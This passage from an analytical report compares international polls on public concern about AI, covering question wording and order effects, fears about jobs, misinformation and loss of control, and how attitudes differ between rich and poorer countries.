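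Pew's guide gives an example of how large such an effect can be. In December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% did when the question came straight after one about President George W. Bush's job performance. If earlier questions had raised AI's score by the same ten points, the score without them would have been about 24%. AI might then have ranked below immigration, but this can't be checked because the press accounts don't give immigration's score.

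That calculation is only an illustration, because order effects are hard to predict. After more than forty years of research on question order, Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, still called it "probably the least developed and most problematic aspect of survey research". He examined effects that depend on how a person answered the earlier question. In this survey, someone who had just said that AI would make society worse might feel that they ought to list it as a concern, while someone who had said it would make society better might feel that they ought not to. The earlier questions would then have raised AI's score most in pessimistic countries such as the United States and Canada, and could have lowered it in Nigeria.

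Public First most likely put the question near the beginning. Pollsters generally ask broad questions before narrow ones for this reason, and a question about general concerns would be out of place halfway through a survey on AI. According to Bezalel, the firm's poll for Tools for Humanity began with demographic and background questions before asking about people's experiences online. That is weak evidence about this survey, but it fits the usual practice.

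Even if the question came early in the survey, an invitation or welcome page that mentioned AI would have reminded respondents of it before they saw the list. It could also have discouraged people with no interest in AI from taking part, and asking the question early would not correct for that self-selection.

### What "AI development" and "concern" could mean

An option's label can change how many people choose it. Pew's guide gives an example from January 2002, a few months after the attacks of 11 September. When Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, 52% of Americans said domestic and 34% said foreign. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose that and 33% chose domestic policy. The more specific words brought a particular danger to mind. "AI development" names no danger, so "AI replacing workers" or "AI getting out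 of control" might have scored higher. Either label might also have scored lower, because it would exclude people whose worry was the other.

"Development" is ambiguous. It can mean companies building more powerful models, or AI's spread through offices, schools and phones. Pew asks about the second, "the increased use" of AI in daily life. Someone who thinks chatbots are ruining their children's homework is complaining about use, and might not think of that as a concern about "AI development".

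The word "concern" can mean a worry or simply a matter that deserves attention. Other pollsters narrow the meaning through the other answers they offer. In Pew's June 2026 poll, where "concerned" was the opposite of "excited", 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally both. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 American adults tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned", 54% "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". About half of Americans did not describe themselves as concerned when milder words were available, although 89% in Pew's poll were at least as concerned as excited. Public First's question, as reported, offered neither an opposite nor milder alternatives to show what respondents meant.

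At least three kinds of people could have ticked AI development:

- **People who think it important.** In 2024 the feeling about AI that Britons chose most often was curiosity, as Public First reported. If most of the third were like this, the result shows that AI has become a major public issue. It gives no support to the claim that people want governments to restrain it.
- **People who are afraid of it.** The result would then be what most headlines took it for, a sign of widespread alarm. It would strengthen the case for regulation, and it would fit the majorities for a pause that Public First found in nearly every country. It still would not show which harm people feared, and rules that protect jobs are very different from rules that keep powerful models under control.
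- **People who fear that their country will fall behind.** They want more AI development, or at least more of it at home. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said being the leader in AI was important. Counting such people as supporters of a slowdown would turn their opinion upside down.

Fear is probably the most common of these motives in rich countries, judging by how Americans answer when pollsters list the alternatives. Whether it is also the most common in Nigeria or Vietnam is much less clear, because most people there seem to welcome AI. Many people will also have had more than one motive. For example, someone can be afraid of AI and even more afraid of a world in which only China has it.

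Translation adds to the uncertainty, because few of the survey's languages have a word with the same range as "concern". The German *Sorge* is close to "worry", whereas the French *préoccupation* can mean little more than something on one's mind. Depending on the words chosen, people in one country could have named what they fear and people in another what they consider important, so part of any difference between France and Germany could come from the translation.

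Public First could settle much of this with answers it already has. It asked the same people whether AI would make society better or worse, so it only needs to compare those who ticked AI development with those who didn't. If fear was the main motive, those who ticked it should be far more pessimistic. If the two groups look alike, people ticked it because they think it matters. In the United States, where 31% expected AI to improve society, similar groups would mean that nearly a third of those who listed AI among their top concerns were optimists. If a third of Americans listed it, about one American in ten would be both "concerned" about AI and hopeful about its effects.

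## Where AI ranks in other surveys of public worries

In the big international surveys of 2026, AI's place among public worries ranged from second out of 20 to unranked. It ranked highest when pollsters asked about the years ahead. The best-known monthly survey of worries did not offer it as an option.

### Worries about one's own country

Ipsos' *What Worries the World* is the natural comparison for Public First's survey. Each month, Ipsos questions about 20,000 adults in 30 countries, including all of Public First's 15 except Nigeria and Vietnam. From 24 April to 8 May 2026, Ipsos asked 23,523 people which three of 18 topics worried them most in their country. Inflation came first at 32%, followed by crime and violence at 31%, unemployment and poverty at 29% each, corruption at 27% and healthcare at 24%.

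AI was not among the 18 topics. Ipsos also left it off the list in January, when crime led with 32%. The list did include coronavirus, which 1% chose in May, and access to credit, which 2% chose. Ipsos has good reason to keep the list stable, since it compares results over more than ten years. But it must have added coronavirus, which went on to lead the ranking for 18 months, and it could add AI in the same way.

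Respondents had three choices each, so the 18 scores could total at most 300%, and they total 292%. Almost everyone who worries about AI must therefore have chosen other topics, most likely unemployment. In May, worry about unemployment rose by eight points in Canada, to 29%, and by six in Singapore, to 54%. Some of the people who chose unemployment may well have been thinking of AI, but the figures don't distinguish them from people who fear an ordinary recession.

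Public First's result gives only a rough idea of how AI would do if Ipsos added it, because the estimate depends on how many issues Public First listed and how many each person could choose. In Ipsos' survey, people would choose three of 19 topics, so the average score would be about 16%. If Public First let people choose three issues from 20, AI did more than twice as well as the average issue, and doing equally well in Ipsos' survey would give it about 36% and first place. If people chose five from 15, AI was only average, and would score about 16% in Ipsos' survey and come about eighth. Both estimates are probably too high, because Ipsos asks about present worries.

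The monthly figures also show that rankings can change quickly with the news. Worry about military conflict between nations fell from about 20% in April, when the Iran conflict was a few weeks old, to 15% in May. In August, according to Ipsos, worry about immigration control in Spain rose 11 points in a month, to 39%. Public First's survey is a single snapshot from the same year. If its fieldwork took place that spring, the Iran conflict had probably made energy security more prominent than usual, which makes it more striking that AI ranked above energy security.

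People rarely mention AI when they answer in their own words. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), produced with the World Governments Summit, has 12 categories of answers, none of them for AI. The economy ranked first or tied for first in 71 of 107 countries, followed by work, politics and safety. But respondents also rarely named other issues that are often in the news. In the median country, 3% named the environment or climate change and 1% named immigration. Gallup asked the question in 2025, so the results don't reflect any growth in concern about AI since then.

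Gallup's World Risk Poll is more personal still, because it asks people to name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety* (Vigers, 2026) reports that one in ten Americans named politics, and that no other country had a higher share. If even politics reaches only 10%, AI is unlikely to get a large share of answers, since few people expect it to hurt them in daily life.

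### Risks to society over the next decade

AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), which the French insurer publishes annually, has the closest match to Public First's question. Ipsos surveyed 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries and, separately, 4,345 people in 62 countries and regions whom AXA calls experts. Respondents ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society, probably by picking five each, since people chose a "top five" in an earlier edition (Claims Journal, 2024). The report covers the next five to ten years.

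The experts ranked "AI and big data" first, up from fourth in 2025, and climate change second. The public ranked climate change first and AI second, up from seventh. Climate change led in every age group, including young people, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026).

Some of the press coverage did not distinguish the experts' ranking from the public's. Intelligent Insurer's *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat*, published on 13 October, attributes the ranking to experts in its first sentence but not in its headline. Two weeks later Chaiyaporn (2026), in *AI Fears Overtake Climate as Top Concern Globally*, wrote that AI had "officially overtaken global warming as the primary concern for citizens". If that article draws on AXA's survey, as its date and subject suggest, it is wrong, because the citizens in the survey ranked climate change above AI.

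The experts who ranked AI first may also have been spread unevenly across the world, as they were in the previous edition. Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2025* (2025) lists 3,595 interviews with experts, including 1,720 in Europe, 500 of which were in France. India had 38. If the 2026 group was similar, AI's first place reflects European opinion far more than Indian opinion. The public sample is far more useful for a comparison with Public First.

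AI rose steeply among the public, from seventh to second in a single year, and a change in the list of risks may partly explain this. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) mentions testing 25 risks, while the 2026 list had 20, including a new one, social fragmentation. At least six of the old risks must therefore have disappeared or merged with others. If any of them had ranked above AI in 2025, AI would have moved up without more people choosing it. But pollsters are more likely to drop risks that few people choose, so most of the rise is probably real.

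AXA's label is also broader than Public First's. Someone who dislikes companies collecting their data could tick "AI and big data" without thinking about AI. But AXA lists cyber risks separately, and people who worry about criminals using AI could have chosen that instead. AXA reports AI's rank but not a percentage, so it is unclear how far AI was behind climate change.

### Threats and priorities for governments

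On 24 November Ipsos (2026) published its *World Affairs & Security Report*, a survey of 30 countries. It found that 77% saw disinformation as a real threat, 76% worried about hacking for fraud or espionage, and 66% believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. Ipsos describes the fear that such a system could escape human control as one of the fastest-growing in the survey.

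Ipsos' figure of 66% is nearly twice Public First's, but the two are not comparable because Ipsos let people call every threat serious. It is also easy to agree that something "could" become a threat. Respondents were worried about the world in general, so they were likely to agree that many things were dangerous. In the same survey, 81% said the world had become more dangerous in the past year, and 64% expected another major conflict involving global powers within 25 years.

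The 11-point gap between disinformation and AI means little for the same reason. A threat that is already real is easier to recognise than one that might emerge from a weapons system few people have heard of. AI can also produce disinformation and help hackers, so some of the people who worried about those threats were probably worried about AI. The survey does show that a large majority takes one rather extreme danger from AI seriously.

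Ipsos also found people unsure whether their governments were prepared for such dangers. In AXA's 2025 survey, 33% of the public thought the authorities were ready for the risks of AI, about the same as for climate change (32%) and geopolitical tensions (33%). People therefore seem to doubt their governments in general rather than on AI in particular. AXA's experts were more critical in 2026, when only 9% of those who put AI among their top risks thought the authorities were well prepared for it, and only 3% in Europe, compared with 13% of experts for climate change.

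Preventing wars and conflicts was the top priority for international cooperation in 21 of the 34 countries covered by the Rockefeller Foundation's *Seeking Security and Opportunity in a Stormy World* (2026), and among the top two in 33. This was the second edition of the foundation's survey on how countries should work together. The polling company Focaldata questioned 35,399 adults, and the countries included China and every country in Public First's survey except Vietnam. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026), which seems to come from the same survey, dates the fieldwork to 21 July to 5 August.

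The foundation's main findings do not include AI's rank. Preventing war came first in 21 countries, so AI could have ranked above it in 13 at most, and very likely did in far fewer. People also want countries to work together on jobs, poverty and health.

This is consistent with Public First's ranking, in which war apparently also came above AI, and with Ipsos' monthly survey, in which only 15% chose military conflict as one of their three main worries. In May only 3% of Brazilians named military conflict as a worry at home, but a Brazilian who is mostly worried about crime can still think that the best use of diplomacy is to stop wars. Headlines about "the world's biggest worry" rarely reflect this distinction. Eight weeks after the Rockefeller report, Euronews' *¿Qué preocupa más al mundo en 2026?* (2026) reported that the world's biggest worry was neither wars nor immigration.

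### Differences of question and differences of opinion

The table sets these results beside Public First's. The two AXA rows come from the same survey.

| Survey | Countries (people) | Question | Choices | First place | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GZERO Media on Public First, June | 15 (over 18,000) | Top concerns for the next five years | Probably a list | Not reported | Just over a third; apparently below inflation, war and climate change |
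| Ipsos, worries, May | 30 (23,523) | Three most worrying topics in own country | 18 topics | Inflation (32%) | Not on the list |
| Gallup, asked in 2025 | 107 | Country's most important problem | Own words | Economy (23%) | No category |
| AXA, public | 19 (24,000) | Impact on society in five to ten years | 20 risks | Climate change | 2nd |
| AXA, experts | 62 (4,345) | Impact on society in five to ten years | 20 risks | AI and big data | 1st |
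| Ipsos, security, November | 30 | Views of security threats | Several threats | Disinformation (77%) | AI-based defence system, 66% |
| Rockefeller Foundation, July and August | 34 (35,399) | Priorities for international cooperation | Not reported | Preventing wars and conflicts | Not reported |

Climate change appears in many of these surveys, so comparing its rank across them helps show how much the question affects the results. It came eleventh out of 18 in Ipsos' monthly survey, with 12%, behind immigration control at 16%. It came first in AXA's public sample. In Public First's survey, climate change apparently ranked above AI, which ranked above immigration, so climate change and immigration were in the opposite order from Ipsos' survey a few weeks earlier.

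Climate change probably ranks low in Ipsos' survey and high in the other two because Ipsos asks what is worrying in people's own country now, while AXA and Public First ask about years to come. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds about the climate in a few weeks. The choice of countries is also an unlikely explanation. If it were important, Public First's countries should differ from the rest in Ipsos' own data. On military conflict, the one issue from that group for which this is easy to check, the 13 countries in both surveys average 15%, the same as all 30.

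There is also some direct evidence that AI ranks higher when people consider a longer period. Over 1,300 experts judged the same risks over several periods for the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). They ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. These were experts, and few members of the public will think as carefully about dates. But the same people gave both answers, so a difference between samples cannot explain the 25-place difference in rank.

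Surveys from similar periods agree fairly well. Both Public First's respondents and AXA's public sample ranked AI below climate change but above energy and geopolitics. AXA used a different pollster and a different list of options, so its results support two of the three comparisons behind Public First's headline. One limitation is that "geopolitical instability" and "geopolitical rivalries" are both formal phrases, which may put people off in both surveys. AI's lead over immigration is harder to check because Ipsos and Gallup measured immigration but not AI, and the ten risks that AXA's experts ranked highest do not include immigration.

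Inflation apparently ranked above AI in Public First's survey, while the public in AXA's survey ranked AI above every economic risk listed. The difference may come from the wording. People notice inflation when they buy food, but "macroeconomic risks" and "financial stability risks" sound remote from daily life. AXA's longer period would also favour AI, since people can hope that prices will settle within ten years.

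A low ranking for AI in one country may also reflect how serious that country's other problems are. In May, 65% of Indonesians chose corruption among their three main worries and 51% chose unemployment. In South Africa, 64% chose unemployment and 51% chose corruption. In the Netherlands, by contrast, no topic got more than 34%. Even if Indonesians and the Dutch were equally worried about AI, Indonesians would be less likely to put it in their top three. National rankings are therefore a poor guide to how people feel about AI, and questions about AI alone are a better one.

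The difference between the public and the experts in AXA's survey is better evidence of a real disagreement, since both groups ranked the same risks. That gap used to be much larger. In AXA (2023), AI ranked fourth among experts, up from 14th the year before, and 11th among the public, up from 19th. The experts kept it in fourth place in 2024 and 2025, as Atlas Magazine reports, while the public moved it up to seventh. By 2026 the two groups agreed on the top two risks and differed only on their order.

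## What people fear from AI

Besides ranking AI against concerns such as inflation and climate change, Public First looked at specific fears about AI. GZERO Media reports that the most common included losing jobs to AI, losing human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. It gives no percentages for these fears, by country or overall, so it is unclear which was most common. When respondents described their fears in their own words, many wrote about AI that "takes control".

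The American results look a little different. Dahlkamp reports that misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or speech) and job loss topped the list in the United States, and that Americans were increasingly worried about how many resources AI consumes. Bad actors create deepfakes and much misinformation, so the American list may largely match the international one, with misuse split into two items. Loss of control is missing, but Dahlkamp names only the leading fears, so it may have ranked just below them.

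AI's use of resources is probably a secondary worry even in America. Gaudiaut (2025), in *America's Biggest AI Concerns*, reports that 27% of American adults surveyed by the data company Statista named AI's power consumption as a concern, while 46% named the manipulation of people, 45% misinformation and 41% the loss of millions of jobs.

Other polls can show how widespread these fears are, but some measure whether people expect a harm, some how much they worry about it, and some which harm they fear most. People can worry a lot about something they think unlikely, because worry also depends on how bad the harm would be and who would suffer. Ranking a fear first means only that the other fears listed seem smaller. A retired teacher might fully expect AI to destroy jobs but worry about it only a little, and be most afraid of a scammer who imitates her grandson's voice.

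### Jobs and inequality

The best international evidence on jobs is the Pew report that Lippert and three colleagues published on 17 September 2026. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Respondents could say that AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years, or that they were not sure.

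According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46% of respondents across the 37 countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 13% expected not much difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were not sure. These medians add up to 93% instead of 100% because each comes from a different country.

Pew also asked whether AI would widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. The national figures in the table come from АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey.

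| Country | AI will mean fewer jobs (%) | AI will widen the gap between rich and poor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76 | 54 |
| Australia | 76 | 52 |
| United States | 71 | 46 |
| Greece | 68 | 42 |
| Canada | 61 | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | not reported |
| France | 60 | not reported |
| Nigeria | 26 | not reported |

Probably 36 of the 37 countries had more people who expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, though press accounts seem to disagree on the number. АПН reports that Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs. TechSpot gives the number as 34, but two of its three exceptions are Thailand and the Philippines, where the most common answer was "not sure". Its figure is therefore probably the number of countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common answer.

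Even in Nigeria, only 27% expected AI to lead to more jobs, while 26% expected fewer, a difference well within the margin of error. Nearly half gave neither answer. Nigerians had the most positive view of AI's effect on society in Public First's survey, so many of them must expect benefits other than jobs, unless the online sample was much more hopeful than the country as a whole.

All the countries near the top of the table are rich. One possible reason is the kind of work people expect AI to replace. According to GZERO Media, fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially strong in advanced economies, where far more people work in offices. TechSpot suggests the same explanation for Pew's results.

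Part of the difference also comes from how many people were unsure. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that only 14% were unsure, while 10% expected not much difference and 5% expected more jobs. Among Americans who gave an opinion, 83% expected fewer jobs. The same calculation with the 37-country medians gives about 68%. This figure is rough because the median for each answer can come from a different country, but it suggests that excluding unsure people would narrow the gap between the United States and the typical country from 25 points to about 15.

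Moira Fagan, who co-wrote the report, linked the difference to awareness. People in richer countries more often say they have heard or read a lot about AI, and people who say this are more likely to expect job losses. This fits the broad contrast between rich and poorer countries, but not the order among the rich ones. More than half of the French had heard a lot about AI, compared with 48% of Americans, yet Americans were 11 points more likely to expect fewer jobs.

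People were also pessimistic about inequality, but less so than about jobs. In all 37 countries, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. In most countries, no more than 10% expected a narrower gap. The highest share was 24%, in Pakistan. In the five countries with both figures, the share expecting a wider gap was 20 to 26 points lower than the share expecting job losses. At least a quarter of Americans must therefore expect fewer jobs without expecting more inequality. Perhaps some of them think AI will mostly replace well-paid office workers, or don't know who will gain.

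Young people were more likely than older ones to expect job losses, both in richer countries (Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden) and in poorer ones (India, Indonesia and Malaysia). In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same share as among those aged 30 to 64. Few people aged 65 and over can be thinking of their own careers, but 63% of them also expected fewer jobs.

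British polls give similar results. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes surveys of the public, young people, students and employers that the polling company Opinium carried out in April. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 57% of the public thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment. That is only four points below the share of Britons who told Pew they expected fewer jobs, although widespread unemployment is a much more serious outcome. Many people apparently don't distinguish between the two, and it would be unwise to read either figure as a precise forecast. Nearly six in ten also agreed with the 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

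### Worry about jobs

The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration of research institutes, asked people to rate on a five-point scale how worried they were that AI, computer programs and other machines would take over "many of the jobs done by humans" within ten years. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the share who were very or somewhat worried in 29 countries. The country average was about 60%, with Finland near the bottom at 43%, the United States at 68% and the Philippines near the top at 82%.

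The Philippines is the clearest example of people worrying about job losses without necessarily expecting them. More Filipinos told Pew they were unsure about AI's effect on jobs than said there would be fewer jobs, so fewer than half expected losses. In a separate survey, about 82% were worried that AI would take over many jobs. The surveys took place at different times and used different wording, but those differences alone can't explain a gap of more than 30 points. People have good reason to worry about losing a job in a country where that can mean poverty, even if they don't know how likely it is.

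In the United States, almost as many people worry about job losses (68%) as expect them (71%). Rich and poorer countries in Pew's results therefore probably differ more in what people expect than in how much they worry. The evidence is thin, though, because most of the 29 countries are rich, and India and South Africa are the only emerging economies that are also in Public First's survey. The fieldwork also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some people answered when ChatGPT was barely known and others when it was widely used.

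Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, and differences between people in the same country for the rest. This makes nationality sound almost irrelevant, but the statistic is easy to misread. The researchers used logistic models, for which the usual formula is

share between countries = v / (v + π²/3)

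where v is the variance between countries in the log-odds of being worried (the logarithm of the share who are worried divided by the share who are not). The term π²/3, about 3.3, represents differences between individuals. It is fixed and large, so v has to be very large before countries account for much of the total. If the share is 6%, v is about 0.21. With an average of 60% worried, roughly two-thirds of countries would then fall between 49% and 70%. So 6% is compatible with differences of 20 points between quite ordinary countries, even though knowing someone's nationality would be a poor way to guess whether they are worried.

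### Misuse, misinformation and privacy

"Misuse" covers anything from a teenager's fake photograph to a government that spies on its citizens, so polls seldom measure it with a single question. The Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey covers one part of it, the threat to privacy. Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), both Canadian, conducted the survey with Ipsos in 16 countries. Almost four in ten people believed AI would compromise their personal privacy (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025, *Ipsos Global Survey*). The share was higher in North America (51%) and Europe (46%).

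People in poorer countries care about privacy at least as much as people in richer ones. The survey found that 84% were concerned about their privacy online, and that nearly everyone in India, Kenya and South Africa worried about how others handle their data. But the belief that AI in particular will make things worse is stronger in richer countries. Perhaps people in India and Kenya already expect so little privacy online that AI doesn't seem to change much, or they think mainly of scams that already worked without AI.

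The evidence is mixed on whether disinformation is mainly a fear in rich countries. Hampson and colleagues write that people in advanced economies associate AI with job loss, biased algorithms and disinformation, while people in emerging economies see it as a way to get better access to healthcare, government services and banking. However, Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes the risks of AI as "areas of universal concern". In that international study, 64% worried that AI content and bots were manipulating elections, and 43% said they had personally experienced or seen many of AI's harms.

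Both can be right, because asking what people associate with AI measures what comes to mind first more than what worries them. A Kenyan may think of clinics when she hears "AI" and still worry about fake videos when a pollster brings up elections. In Ipsos' security survey of 30 countries, 77% saw disinformation as a real threat, which also suggests that the worry is widespread. Misinformation is probably the most widely shared of the fears on the American list, though it comes to mind more readily in rich countries.

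People also mean different things by misinformation. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), an American poll of 1,519 people in May, found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation "in AI output", which covers chatbot errors as well as deliberate lies. That 86% could easily include people who have caught a chatbot inventing a court case but don't fear bad actors.

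Fear of deliberate misuse is common. In open-ended interviews by YouGov in 2026, 32% of British participants brought up misuse and harms. One man imagined someone copying a child's voice to send a parent a false alarm. In Australia, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns. The group wants stricter rules, so its choice of questions warrants some caution, but Pew also found Australians unusually pessimistic about jobs.

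### Loss of control

Press accounts don't give the number of Public First's respondents who wrote about AI taking control, only that there were "many", which out of 18,000 could be 500 or 5,000. Still, these people thought of the danger without a list to prompt them. But films have made almost everyone familiar with the idea of machines turning on their makers, so some respondents may have described this scenario because it came to mind easily, even if it isn't what they worry about most.

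The phrase "takes control" has at least two meanings. Civiqs (2025), an American polling company, asked people why they considered AI unsafe and sorted their answers into themes, with "Lack of Control and Regulation" separate from "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario". People in the first group may want a regulator to oversee technology companies, while people in the second fear that no regulator could stop the machines. Depending on how Public First read the answers, both could count as fear that AI "takes control", but they call for quite different policies.

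International pollsters do not seem to have asked people directly how much they worry about humans losing control of AI. The closest result comes from Ipsos' security survey, in which 66% believed that an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. Some of them may have been thinking of a system that fires by mistake, or one that an enemy takes over.

The Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey asked about trust in AI. About 51% of respondents had confidence in "narrow" AI, meaning systems for a single task such as translation or filtering spam. Confidence fell when the questions used terms such as "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence", which refer to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Hampson and colleagues believe these terms make people think of machines beyond human control. That is plausible, but people also tend to trust unfamiliar things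 less than familiar ones. The result doesn't show how much fear or unfamiliarity contributed to the fall, and the article doesn't give its size.

Loss of control is one of the main fears in Public First's results, but it is the one other surveys confirm least, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. There is also no good basis for calling it a rich-country fear, because GZERO Media links only fears about jobs to rich countries.

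### How the question changes the order

The effect of how a question is asked is easiest to see in the United States, because so many polls there have asked about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, almost the same as Pew's result in June. Polls that asked about worry, or about people's biggest concerns, gave very different figures.

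| American results | What people had to do | Misinformation (%) | Job loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, May 2026 | Rate their concern about each danger | 86 | 82 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Say whether there will be fewer jobs | not asked | 71 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Say whether job opportunities will decrease | not asked | 70 |
| Bautista and colleagues, 2024 | Rate their worry about AI taking many jobs | not asked | 68 |
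| Gaudiaut, 2025 | Name their concerns about AI | 45 | 41 |

The share of Americans who fear for jobs ranges from 41% to 82%, depending on the question. Opinion has changed over these two years, but Pew's figure rose by only seven points, far too little to explain the range. Comparing fears across different polls can therefore give opposite results. With Pew's figure for jobs and Gaudiaut's for misinformation, job losses lead by 71% to 45%. With Gaudiaut's figure for jobs and Verasight's for misinformation, misinformation leads by 86% to 41%. Misinformation was four points ahead in each of the two polls that measured both.

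The share of people reported as worried also depends on how much concern counts as worry. Of the Americans Verasight surveyed, 33% were extremely concerned about misinformation, 58% were at least very concerned, and 86% were at least somewhat concerned.

Overlapping options affect rankings of fears too. In Gaudiaut's results, jobs came third, behind manipulation and misinformation. If those two had been a single item, jobs would have come second. The combined item would have scored between 46% and 91%, depending on how many people named both. Public First's American list also has separate entries for misinformation and deepfakes.

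The ranking of fears from a single set of interviews can change depending on whether one counts mentions or people. YouGov found that ethics, fairness and social impact came up more often in total than misuse, because those who cared about these topics returned to them repeatedly, but more people mentioned misuse (32% compared with 26%).

These reversals are possible because most people who fear one thing about AI also fear the others. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which participants rated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated clearly highest, and the rest were close together. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This is the same evidence in another form, because if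 every pair of 16 items has a correlation of 0.48, the main factor must account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16 of the variation, or 51%. Clearer Thinking, the website that published the study, treats it as separate evidence of a general level of worry.

Still, much of what polls record as fear of deepfakes or fear for jobs seems to be a general unease about AI, which people attach to whatever harm the pollster mentions. A law against deepfakes might be a good idea, but it would probably reassure people less than the polls on deepfakes suggest.

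## How hope and worry differ between countries

When Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse, people in richer countries were generally more negative than people in poorer ones. The United States and Canada had the most negative net scores, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, according to GZERO Media. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The other six countries fall between Germany and Brazil. Three are advanced economies (Japan, Poland and Singapore) and three are emerging ones (Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa). The order of these six is unclear, including whether Poles are more hopeful than South Africans.

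Press reports give an exact net score only for the United States, which Dahlkamp puts at −9. The United States and Canada had the two lowest scores, so the other 13 countries must have scored about −9 or better. The French, third from the bottom, were therefore at most mildly pessimistic on balance. In Germany, optimists may have been as common as pessimists.

Ipsos, Pew and Gallup asked people how AI makes them feel, which differs from what they expect it to do. Their 2026 results seem to contradict each other. Gallup reported widespread optimism, while Pew found more concern than excitement in most countries.

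### Excited and nervous at once

In its AI Monitor survey, Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. Averaged across countries, 51% were excited and 50% were nervous in 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that the same people often feel both.

The averages alone can't show this. If everyone is excited, nervous, both or neither, then

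share who feel both = share excited + share nervous − 100% + share who feel neither

With averages of 51% and 50%, the share of people who feel both emotions is only one point higher than the share who feel neither. Almost everyone could feel just one of the two, or about half could feel both and the rest neither. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual answers, which Ipsos has.

Gallup's interviews suggest how one person could answer yes to both of Ipsos' questions without contradicting themselves. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Gallup tried asking whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future, and many resisted the choice. One woman in India called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was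 proud of ChatGPT, which he counted as his company's 15th employee, but uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would end up killing people.

A country can therefore be unusual in its excitement, its nervousness or both. Britain is unusual in both, as Ipsos' *The British reserve* shows:

| Result from the 2026 AI Monitor | Britain (%) | 32-country average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excited by products and services using AI | 29 | 51 |
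| Nervous about them | 62 | 50 |
| Say they have profoundly changed daily life | 35 | 54 |
| Trust companies using AI to protect personal data | 37 | 47 |
| Trust AI not to discriminate or show bias | 38 | 55 |
| Use AI tools they don't fully trust | 50 | 63 |
| Workers who say AI saved them time in the past year | 45 | 62 |
| Workers who fear AI will replace them within five years | 22 | 35 |

Britain is 12 points above average on nervousness but 22 points below on excitement, so its low excitement is more unusual than its nervousness. The two British figures add up to 91%, so at least 9% of Britons were neither excited nor nervous, or didn't know. Some Britons also approve of AI without being excited about it, since 38% said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks.

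British workers are less afraid than most of losing their own jobs to AI, even though Britain is a nervous country overall. Much of their worry seems to be about other people. In the survey, 56% of Britons expected AI to make the job market worse, and only 14% expected it to make it better. One British participant in Gallup's interviews was not so worried for themselves but was worried about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Another possible explanation is that many Britons have yet to see AI do anything impressive at work, and so don't expect it to replace them.

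### Pew's balance of concern and excitement

Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results for 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The more excited group made up at most 30% of respondents in every country, and it outnumbered the more concerned group only in Israel and South Korea.

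The 2026 round covered 37 countries, and concern again outweighed excitement in most of them. АПН reports that the share of people who were mainly concerned was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%), and Canada (50%). Lippert and her colleagues describe concern as especially widespread in high-income countries, so Brazil, a middle-income country, is an exception.

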